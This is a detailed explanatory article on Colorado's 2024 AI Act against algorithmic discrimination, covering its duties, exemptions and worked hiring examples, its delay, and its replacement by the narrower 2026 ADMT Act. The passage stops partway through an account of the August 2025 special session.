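# The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act: what it required, why it never took effect, and the law that replaced it

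## What is the Colorado AI Act, and did it take effect?

The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act was a 2024 state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, a school place, medical care or a government benefit. It never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, then replaced it less than seven weeks before the new date with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027.

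Two laws therefore go by similar names. Senate Bill 24-205 is the 2024 Act, and Senate Bill 26-189 is the 2026 Act, or ADMT Act, after "automated decision-making technology", its term for the software it regulates. People use these names inconsistently. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page attaches the ADMT name to the 2024 bill, while Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the 2026 law "a new Colorado AI Act". A headline saying the Colorado AI Act starts in January 2027 refers to the 2026 law.

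| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the 2024 Act, with a start date of February 1, 2026 |
| August 28, 2025 | Polis signs SB25B-004, which moves the start to June 30, 2026 |
| February 1, 2026 | The original start date passes without the law in force |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the 2026 Act, which repeals and replaces the 2024 Act |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 Act takes effect, for decisions made from that day on |

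The February date still circulates, probably because it was correct for more than a year. That changed after a special session of the legislature in August 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) reports that lawmakers could not agree on any substantive change, so they delayed the Act by five months. Government Technology (2025), a trade magazine, reported the same signing date and delay. The replacement followed in May 2026, and Ropes & Gray concluded that the 2024 Act "will not take effect". Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* likewise says the Act was replaced before its requirements took effect.

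Under section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for some rulemaking powers, an appropriation and a few other provisions that took effect on passage. The repeal of the 2024 Act is not among those exceptions. Read literally, the bill therefore left the old law on the books past June 30, with its duties applying for six months. The law firms do not read it that way, and neither does the advocacy group EPIC, whose *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the bill as a further delay of the effective date.

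The point has had little practical weight in any case, because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act and a federal court had tied his hands. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which came in a lawsuit by xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded. It bars enforcement over any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on an injunction motion that xAI was then preparing, and it covers a replacement law from the same session too. (One more date can mislead: the legislature's record of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists May 14, 2026 as the effective date. The rulemaking provisions did start that day. The duties on companies did not.)

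As of early December 2026, the January 1 date stands, and the attorney general's revised draft rules of October 6 keep it. Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Colorado's regular legislative sessions run from January to May, so only a special session or a court order could move the date in time.

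Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applied to employers, landlords and other companies in the meantime, whatever software they used. Davis Wright Tremaine also points to the Colorado Privacy Act, a separate law that lets people opt out of some automated profiling in decisions about lending, housing, insurance and similar matters. But a company can refuse the opt-out if a human was involved in the decision, as long as it gives the person certain information about it.

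### What the tools do

An automated decision tool turns facts about a person into a score, rank or recommendation, and someone acts on the result.

A résumé ranker helps employers who receive more résumés than they want to read. The software extracts job titles, dates, skills and schools from each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how well these details match the job description or the résumés of people the employer hired before. If 900 people apply and a recruiter opens only the top 50, nobody reads the other 850 résumés or deliberately rejects those applicants.

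A tenant-screening company collects an applicant's credit file, eviction filings and criminal records, weights them by a formula and sends the landlord either a numerical score or a recommendation to accept, decline or ask for a larger deposit. The landlord may never look at the records themselves. If the formula counts eviction filings but ignores how the cases ended, a tenant who won an eviction case scores the same as one who lost.

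A credit model estimates how likely a new applicant is to default, using a formula that statisticians fit to a large set of past loans. The lender then picks the cut-offs. It might approve anyone below a 4 percent risk, refuse anyone above 10 percent, and charge the people in between a higher rate. A lender using the model can therefore leave an applicant worse off without refusing them, and the 2026 Act's definition of an adverse outcome includes materially worse terms as well as denials.

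In each case the software produces a score, and a person or company decides what to do with it. That decision may involve weighing the score against other evidence or accepting it without review. Defining how much a score must influence a decision before the law applies is one of the hardest drafting problems in this field, and the two Colorado Acts use different wording for it.

### How a tool can disadvantage a group without knowing who belongs to it

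US law forbids basing many kinds of decisions on protected characteristics such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. Keeping those facts out of the software doesn't work very well as a safeguard, because other facts can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for the missing ones. A ZIP code can stand in for race, a graduation year for age, and a break in employment for having raised children.

In a hypothetical case, an employer gets 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and 100 people in each group have the skills the job needs. The résumé ranker screens for those skills, but it also drops anyone who has been out of work for more than a year in the past five years. Its data doesn't include applicants' sex.

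| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants with the required skills | 100 | 100 |
| Skilled applicants with a long employment gap | 10 | 40 |
| Applicants who reach the recruiter | 90 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 30% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Here the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's (30 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.67), though the two groups are equally skilled. Without the gap rule, both rates would be 50 percent. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and 0.67 is well below 0.8.

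It is only a warning sign. With 400 applicants, a difference this large would arise by chance about two times in a thousand. With 40 applicants and the same percentages, nine men and six women would get through, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Software can learn the gap rule without anyone writing it down. If past managers passed over people with gaps, and a vendor trains a ranker on the résumés of people those managers hired, the ranker will tend to score applicants with gaps lower. Deleting the gap field may not fix this, because a model can infer much the same information from graduation dates and years of experience. Holding no data on applicants' sex, which looks like a safeguard, makes the problem harder to find because the employer can't calculate the selection rates for men and women.

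The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer would be doing this if it told its vendor to take ten points off every woman's score, or if it chose the gap rule to keep women out. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The gap rule in the example may qualify, even if no one intended to keep women out.

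The outcome is uncertain because the employer may be able to justify the practice. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. If it does, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer's defense of the gap rule would depend on whether people with long gaps really do the job worse.

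Both ideas went into the 2024 Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantages a person or group because of a protected characteristic. Because the treatment or impact had to be "unlawful," unequal selection rates alone would not have met the definition.

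Both Acts divide the people involved into three roles. The developer is the company that makes the tool or substantially modifies it. The deployer is the company that uses it to make decisions about people. The consumer is the person the decision is about. If a software firm sells a résumé ranker to a hospital chain and a nurse applies for a job there, the software firm is the developer, the hospital chain is the deployer and the nurse is the consumer. A consumer doesn't have to be buying anything, and the 2026 Act's definition explicitly includes employees and job applicants.

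The split matters because each side knows something the other doesn't. The software firm knows what data went into the ranker and what the ranker does badly. The hospital knows who applied, who got through and what else its managers considered.

### Why Colorado acted, and in what sense it was first

Discrimination by software was already illegal, but the older law is mostly enforced only after someone complains, and the nurse in the example has little evidence for a complaint. She may not know that software ranked her. She can't see how other applicants fared, so she can't work out a selection rate, and she has no obvious way to find out if the ranker has her dates of employment wrong. The 2024 Act would have required companies to take reasonable care in advance to protect people from discrimination, and to document that care with a good deal of paperwork.

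Consumer advocates liked the rights the bill would give people who were rejected. In Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, policy analyst Grace Gedye welcomed the rights to an explanation, to correct wrong information and to appeal. But she called the bill only a step in the right direction and warned that, without aggressive enforcement, companies would interpret it in bad faith.

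Some of the motive for the law was personal. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) recounts a story that James Rashad Coleman, the president of the state senate, told at the signing of the 2026 Act. Coleman had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. This is one man's experience, and nothing in the account suggests that software was involved, but it shows the fear behind the law, which is that software that ranks applicants, if trained on decisions like that one, would repeat them for every employer that bought it. The bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said at the same event that he had never wanted to hurt AI, which he called "a great tool".

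There is a good case for automated hiring tools. A hiring manager's prejudice is hard to prove and harder to remove, whereas a formula treats the same résumé the same way each time, so an outsider can test it and its maker can change it. The worry is that a bad formula can shut the same person out of every firm that licenses it, far beyond the reach of any one manager.

When Colorado passed the Act in 2024, Congress had passed no general law on AI in private decisions, and no other state had a law this broad. Davis Wright Tremaine calls Colorado the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. Holland & Knight (2026) more precisely describes the Act as the first US law to put broad obligations on both developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The 2024 Act defined these as systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one.

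Earlier laws each dealt with one industry or one kind of duty. New York City had required bias audits of hiring software, Colorado had regulated insurers' algorithms since 2021, and Utah had passed a law on telling people when they are dealing with generative AI two months before Colorado passed its AI Act. The Colorado AI Act covered hiring, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and government services, and applied to the companies that build the software as well as those that use it.

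Calling the 2024 Act "comprehensive" is still generous, because it mainly covered decisions about individuals and did not try to address other problems, such as election deepfakes or catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Colorado was "first" only in enacting such a law, since the Act never took effect.

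## What did the 2024 Act require?

The 2024 Act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most of the remaining text set out the documents, notices and reviews that went with this broad duty. In August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* delayed the Act's start date but did not change the duties.

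### Which systems the Act covered

The definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful treatment or impact based on age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status, or any other characteristic that state or federal law protects. Perceived characteristics counted as well as actual ones. A system that ranked applicants lower for foreign-sounding names could therefore have discriminated even against people whose families had lived in the United States for generations.

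In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) suggested that the word "unlawful" might show that the sponsor meant to confirm that existing civil rights law applied to AI, not to expand that law. Industry still complained that it was unclear how the Act would interact with civil rights law, and some advocates feared that the Act would weaken existing rights.

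The definition had three exceptions. The first allowed a company to use a system solely to test it for discrimination or to make sure it complied with the law. Without this exception, a vendor that fed its ranker pairs of identical résumés under men's and women's names might have worried that the test itself was a violation. The second allowed a company to use a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Its wording would cover software that picks extra colleges to recruit from, but it is much less clear that it would cover adding points to some applicants' scores after they applied. This exception was later challenged in court. The third was for private clubs that are not open to the public.

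The Act defined "artificial intelligence system" very broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its use. A language model that wrote advertisements for a furniture shop would not be high-risk, but the same model would become high-risk if a landlord used it to choose tenants.

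A consequential decision was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a person received any of eight things, or on their cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The person had to be a Colorado resident, and the developer or deployer had to do business in the state. So a Utah company doing business in Colorado would have owed duties to an applicant from Denver but not to one from Wyoming. Rice and colleagues pointed out that, unlike state privacy laws, the Act had no minimum revenue or volume of data below which a company was exempt.

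The hardest cases depended on the meaning of "substantial factor". An AI system's output counted if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, even if it didn't alter the outcome in that case. The definition also included any content, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. If a recruiter reads all 900 résumés in the order that software ranked them, the ranking could change who gets an interview, because people read the 800th résumé less carefully than the eighth. The ranking software is therefore probably high-risk, even though a human reads every résumé. Software that only summarizes each résumé probably counts too, if the recruiter relies on the summaries.

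The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024) asked the public whether this definition was clear enough. Five months later, the *Report and Recommendations* (2025) of the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, a group of legislators, company representatives and advocates, listed the definition among the points of firm disagreement.

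The Act excluded two kinds of system outright. The first was systems intended for a narrow procedural task, such as putting applications in date order. The second was systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, such as one that alerts a bank when a loan officer becomes stricter. This second exclusion applied only if the system was not intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review.

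It also listed 18 everyday technologies:

- anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, anti-malware, antivirus, cybersecurity, firewalls, and spam and robocall filters
- calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases and data storage
- networking, internet domain registration, website loading, web caching and web hosting
- AI-enabled video games
- chatbots that give information, referrals or recommendations under a policy that forbids discriminatory or harmful content

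But the Act still covered anything on this list that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Only systems that did this were high-risk anyway, so the list excluded almost nothing. Rice and colleagues accepted that critics might find the list redundant, and guessed that the sponsor included it for clarity and to prevent complaints that the law was too broad.

### What developers had to do

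Developers had to take reasonable care to guard against discrimination that they knew their systems might cause, or should have foreseen, but only in the systems' "intended and contracted uses". A vendor that sold a ranker for warehouse jobs would not have had to guard against a landlord using it to choose tenants. As Rice and colleagues explained, this was a weaker obligation than the outright bans on algorithmic discrimination in bills from California and the District of Columbia. Under a ban, a discriminatory result can be enough for a violation. Under a duty of care, the attorney general would probably have had to look at the circumstances and at industry standards to decide if the company had taken sensible precautions. (The 2026 Act has no such duty, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).)

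The developer's largest paperwork duty was to give the deployer a file on the system. The file had to describe the system's purpose, intended outputs and benefits, foreseeable uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, and known or foreseeable limitations. It had to summarize the type of training data and explain how the developer had checked that data for bias, evaluated the system, and tried to reduce discrimination. It also had to explain how a person should monitor the system in use. As far as feasible, the developer also had to supply whatever the deployer needed for its own impact assessment. The Act suggested doing this with model cards and dataset cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset. A company that built a system only for its own use did not have to write the file.

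Each developer also had to publish a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, summarizing the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The developer had to keep the statement accurate and update it within 90 days of substantially modifying any of these systems.

A developer also had to disclose risks of algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general and to every deployer it knew of. It had 90 days to do so after its own testing showed that a system in use had caused such discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or after it received a credible report from a deployer that this had happened. Rice and colleagues noted that this duty went further than the Connecticut bill on which Colorado had modeled its law. Companies objected that a developer is badly placed to discover what happens on its customers' premises. It was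 also unclear whether a developer would have to report each complaint of bias against one person, or only an unlawful pattern against a group.

The attorney general could demand the deployer's file from the developer, who had 90 days to provide it. None of these disclosure duties required a developer to reveal a trade secret or anything that would create a security risk. *Colorado's SB24-205*, a New Mexico Legislature handout for lawmakers, lists critics' complaint that companies could use this exemption to hide evidence of discrimination by calling it a trade secret.

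### What deployers had to do

Deployers owed the same reasonable care but had more duties because they dealt with the people affected. Each needed a risk management policy and program that specified the principles, processes and staff it used to find and reduce discrimination. It had to keep the program up to date for as long as it used the system. Whether a program was reasonable depended on the deployer's size and complexity, how it used its systems and how sensitive the data was. It also depended on outside guidance, chiefly the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organization. One program could cover several systems.

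The impact assessment was a written study of a particular system. A deployer had to complete one for any system it deployed on or after the start date, repeat it at least once a year, and do another within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, context and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it
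- the categories of data going in and the outputs coming out
- the categories of data the deployer used to customize the system, if any
- the metrics used to judge its performance and known limitations
- how the deployer told people about the system
- how it monitored the system after putting it into use

After a modification, the deployer also had to state how closely its use of the system had matched the developer's intentions. It could hire someone else to complete the assessment, use one assessment for a set of comparable systems, or reuse one it had written for another law if the scope was reasonably similar. It had to keep the assessments and their records for at least three years after it last deployed the system.

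A "substantial modification" was a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. If a system kept learning after it was sold, the resulting changes did not require a new assessment as long as the deployer had planned for them in its initial assessment and the technical documentation included them. A deployer that substantially modified a product also became a developer under the Act.

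Separately, the deployer had to review each system at least annually to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The first review was due by the Act's start date. The Act prescribed no test for either the review or the assessment. For example, it did not require employers to calculate selection rates or set a limit on the gap between groups. Rice and colleagues saw some sense in this, because New York City had drawn criticism for writing undeveloped or inappropriate metrics into its law on hiring software. But they also reported the advocates' worry, which seems fair, that companies would have too much freedom to declare their own systems nondiscriminatory.

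The deployer also had to post a statement on its website describing the high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks and, in detail, what information it collected. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. The attorney general could also demand the deployer's policy, assessments and records.

The Act required deployers to notify each person before a high-risk system made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about them. The notice had to describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and give the deployer's contact information. If the person had a right to opt out of profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act, the notice had to mention that too.

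If the decision went against the person, three more things followed:

1. A statement of the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from.
2. A chance to correct wrong personal data that the system had processed.
3. A chance to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The deployer could refuse an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for instance where delay might endanger a life.

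The notices had to be in every language in which the deployer ordinarily dealt with consumers, and accessible to people with disabilities. A deployer could withhold trade secrets, but it had to tell the person it was doing so and why. The enacted text sets no 45-day limit for the reasons, the correction or the appeal, although *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a chart comparing the two Acts, lists one for responding to people's requests under the 2024 Act. The Colorado Privacy Act does have a 45-day limit, which may explain the entry.

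The Act also required any developer or deployer offering an AI system intended to interact with consumers to make sure those consumers knew they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty was not limited to AI used for high-risk decisions, so it would have covered a shop's customer-service chatbot that only answered questions about deliveries.

### The presumption and the defense

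If the attorney general sued a company, the Act created a rebuttable presumption that the company had used reasonable care, as long as it had complied with the section that applied to it and with any further requirements in the attorney general's rules.

Under Colorado's Rule of Evidence 301, which the Colorado Supreme Court has quoted in a negligence case, a presumption in a civil case requires the other side to produce evidence against it but does not shift the burden of proof. Unless a court read the Act as setting a different rule, the attorney general could have rebutted the presumption, despite the complete file, by producing some evidence of carelessness. An email showing that a manager knew the ranker was dropping skilled women and decided to leave it alone might have been enough.

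The wording was also slightly circular. The sections a company had to comply with included the duty of reasonable care itself, so read literally, the Act required a company to have used reasonable care before a court would presume that it had. The legislature presumably meant the other duties in the section. Rules could have clarified this, and the attorney general's staff asked in 2024 what else a company should have to do to qualify for the presumption. Rice's chart shows that the rulemaking was still unfinished when the legislature took up the replacement bill in 2026.

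A company that had broken the law could use the affirmative defense if it proved two things. First, it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. Second, it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. A company that fixed a problem only after a newspaper exposed it would have struggled to meet the first condition.

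For the risk management program, the Act listed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 "or" another recognized framework that was at least as strict, but for the defense it listed NIST "and" ISO/IEC 42001. Read literally, the defense required a company that relied on NIST to follow the ISO standard as well, unless it chose an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated. Compliance with NIST's framework is also hard to prove, because the framework is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. The Act also did not define "cure". A company could cure a missing notice by sending it late, but it is less clear how an employer could cure a year of biased rejections after other people had been hired.

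Both protections applied only in cases brought by the attorney general and did not help a company facing a claim under ordinary discrimination law. Penalties in the attorney general's cases could reach $20,000 per violation, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

### Who was exempt

Small deployers were exempt from the requirements for a risk management program, impact assessments, an annual review and a website statement. To qualify, a company had to have fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and use the system as the developer intended. It could not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning had to use data from other sources. It also had to share with consumers any comparable impact assessment it received from the developer. These conditions applied for as long as the system was in use, so a company would have lost the exemption if it grew to 50 full-time-equivalent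 employees.

Even a small deployer that qualified for the exemption had to use reasonable care, give consumers the required notices, explain adverse decisions, and let consumers correct their data and appeal. Small developers had no exemption, so a three-person start-up selling a tenant-screening model had the same duties as a large software company.

Rice and colleagues traced the small-deployer exemption to a concern raised about the Connecticut bill, that small firms buying off-the-shelf hiring software have few resources to study it. But headcount is a rough guide to risk, since a property manager with 20 employees can screen thousands of tenants. Rice and colleagues also noted that the Federal Trade Commission had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

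Several regulated industries had their own exemptions, and most of these were conditional:

| Who or what | Condition |
|---|---|
| Insurers, and developers of the AI systems they use | Colorado's existing law on insurers' algorithms applies to them |
| Banks and credit unions | Regulators examine them under AI rules at least as strict, which require regular discrimination audits and action against any discrimination |
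| Health providers and plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | The AI makes a health-care recommendation that a provider must act on, and it is not "high risk" |
| Systems that a federal agency has approved, such as some medical devices | The agency acted within its authority |
| Work under contracts with the Commerce Department, the Defense Department or NASA | The system is not for decisions about jobs or housing |

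A hospital could therefore have been exempt when its software suggested a treatment to a doctor but fully covered when its software ranked applicants for a nursing job. Rice and colleagues could not tell whether "high risk" meant the same in the health exemption as it did elsewhere in the Act. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove it applied. Other provisions protected activities such as obeying other laws, fighting fraud without facial recognition, doing scientific research and testing a product before release.

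### One rejection under the Act

Suppose a company with 300 employees buys the résumé ranker from the earlier example, which drops anyone who has been out of work for more than a year in the past five. The company advertises a job in Denver, and 400 Colorado residents apply. The ranker passes 150 of them to the recruiter. The other 250 include a well-qualified accountant who spent two years at home with a child.

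The Act was meant to cover AI used in hiring. Loeb & Loeb's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gave résumé scanning as an example of a high-risk system, and the National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024) predicted that employers would "almost certainly be deployers", particularly in hiring.

| Stage | Vendor | Employer |
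|---|---|---|
| Before the ranker is used | Take reasonable care over the gap rule; give the employer the file on the ranker; publish a statement | Set up a risk program; begin the impact assessment; publish a statement |
| When the accountant applies | Nothing owed to her directly | Notify her, before the decision, that the ranker will play a part |
| When the employer rejects her | Nothing owed to her directly | Give her the reasons and a chance to correct her data and appeal |
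| Afterwards | Report discrimination that it finds, or that a deployer credibly reports, to the attorney general and all known deployers | Review the ranker annually; repeat the assessment; report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general |

Her statement of reasons would have had to explain that the ranker removed her because of an employment gap, before any person read her résumé, and that it used employment dates taken from the résumé. If the software had mistaken a period of self-employment for a gap, she could have corrected the error. Because her gap was real, she would have had to appeal instead. A person would then have reviewed her application, but the Act did not require that person to set the gap rule aside. The 249 other applicants whom the ranker dropped would have had the same rights, so the employer would have had to prepare 250 statements and handle any corrections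 and appeals that followed.

The Colorado Privacy Act's opt-out would not have helped her. That law does not protect people acting as job applicants, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)* page.

The impact assessment is less certain to have caught the problem. It only had to include what was reasonably known or available to the employer, and an employer that doesn't record applicants' sex has no selection rates to compare. Still, women are well known to take more time out of work to raise children, so a careful employer that knew about the gap rule should have foreseen the risk without statistics. But it would have depended on the vendor to tell it about the rule. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI hiring tools, notes that the vendor can't see how the tool behaves at the employer,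 while the employer can't see inside the tool. The Act listed the contents of the assessment and much of what the vendor had to supply, but left the choice of measurements to the companies. The paper therefore goes too far when it says that Colorado left the information necessary for assessments undefined.

An employer that collected the figures and saw the gap would not necessarily have had to report it. A deployer had to report only when it discovered that a system "has caused" algorithmic discrimination, which by definition had to be unlawful, so an employer that believed it could justify the gap rule might have concluded that it had nothing to report. The vendor's duty began earlier, when its testing showed that discrimination was reasonably likely. But the employer had to report only to the attorney general, not to the vendor. If neither the employer nor the attorney general told the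 vendor, other employers could have gone on using the same ranker without a warning.

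## Why was the law delayed and then repealed?

Less than a month after the 2024 Act became law, Colorado's governor, its attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to rewrite it. The rewrite took almost two years, mostly because software companies, their customers and groups representing rejected applicants could not agree on who should be responsible when a tool discriminates. Lawmakers delayed the Act to June 2026 after an attempt to settle that question failed, then repealed it after a later attempt succeeded.

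### Polis signs, then asks for changes

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state senate, worked on his bill with Connecticut senator James Maroney. They wanted their two states to pass identical laws that others could copy. *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, published by The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, reports that Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version as Colorado's bill neared its final votes, and that the Polis administration urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force. He went ahead alone, and the bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7.

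Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations", which he explained in a letter to lawmakers. He objected to its "complex compliance regime" (quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*) and worried that separate state laws would hold back a young industry. His most basic objection was that discrimination law generally prohibits intentional conduct, while this bill regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent" (quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024).

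The Act's treatment of disparate impact was less new than claimed, since federal employment law already recognized disparate impact and the Act applied only to unlawful impact. Its bigger change was requiring companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

Polis signed the bill anyway because it would not take effect for more than 20 months. He told reporters that this left "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). The delay also gave opponents time to undo the law.

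The promise to rewrite it came on June 13, 2024, in an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024) that Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez all signed. They committed themselves to work on five changes:

- a narrower definition of AI, limited to the riskiest systems
- a focus on developers, and less on small companies that merely use AI inside someone else's software
- investigation by the attorney general after the fact, in place of disclosure in advance
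- an "appeal" that would mean complaining to the attorney general, not asking the company to reconsider
- other measures to make the state welcoming to new technology, especially young companies

They also said they were open to delaying the law. Because the sponsor had signed the letter, companies had little reason to spend heavily on compliance. The letter's second item, moving the burden from the software's users to its makers, also led to the later quarrel because it gave the two groups opposite interests.

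### The bill that died in May 2025

A legislative task force reported in February 2025 that its members still disagreed on central points. Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 on April 28, with only days left in the session. *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, the core of the 2024 Act.

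In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called the bill "inadequate" and recommended delaying the law if the legislature couldn't fix it in time. His office had testified in 2024 that the original bill had too few guardrails. On May 5, a Senate committee killed SB 25-318 by 5 votes to 2 (Colorado General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections*, 2025). In IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, privacy lawyer David Stauss attributed this partly to developers and deployers disagreeing over who should be responsible for how a model is used after its release.

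The bill's failure seemed to surprise Polis, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Later that day, he, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress sent lawmakers a letter asking them to postpone the law. William Lindstedt, a Democratic representative, tried to pass a delay late at night, but Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the 2024 Act, stopped him. The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* reported her argument that one delay would lead to another while the giant technology companies operated with little oversight. She was right that more delays would follow. The 11-month delay she blocked would have moved the start to January 2027, when the replacement law is now due to begin.

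### Who pays: the August 2025 special session

Polis got another chance in August, when he called lawmakers into a special session to close a budget gap of about $750 million that he and they blamed on the new federal tax law. He added the AI law to the agenda, saying it "inadvertently imposes high costs on the state, local governments, and covered businesses", according to the television station Denver7. Rodriguez thought a special session was the wrong place to take up the law.

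Lawmakers introduced four competing bills. One would have repealed the law and relied on discrimination rules that apply regardless of the technology used. Another would have limited the law to employment and public safety. A third, House Bill 1008, had bipartisan sponsors and industry support, and would have left only minimal disclosure duties. The fourth was Rodriguez's own Senate Bill 4. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, which is sympathetic to the law, cites an Axios count of roughly 150 lobbyists hired to influence Rodriguez's bill.

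Senate Bill 4 would have replaced the 2024 Act with a "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act". The introduced text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. It instead required companies to tell people when software would influence a decision about them, and afterwards to list the 20 personal characteristics that most affected the output. It also made developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" when the use of a tool led to a violation of law.

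Joint and several liability determines who bears the loss when one defendant can't pay. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70 percent at fault and the software vendor 30 percent. Colorado law ordinarily has each defendant pay only its own share, so if the employer is bankrupt, the applicant collects $30,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the vendor, which would then have to try to recover $70,000 from the employer.

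The first version of the bill gave developers a way out. A vendor could escape shared liability by proving that the customer had misused the tool and that it had itself taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. It also had to show either that it could not have foreseen the misuse or that it had expressly forbidden it. On Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez offered an amendment that removed this safe harbor. According to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, a developer would now share liability if any one of three things was true:

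1. The deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
2. The deployer used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably have anticipated.
3. The deployer's own data and judgment had not materially altered the output.

The third condition was the harshest. If a landlord violated the contract by choosing tenants with a tool made to rank warehouse job applicants, the vendor could have relied on the original safe harbor. Under the amendment, the vendor might have been liable simply because the landlord used the scores unaltered.

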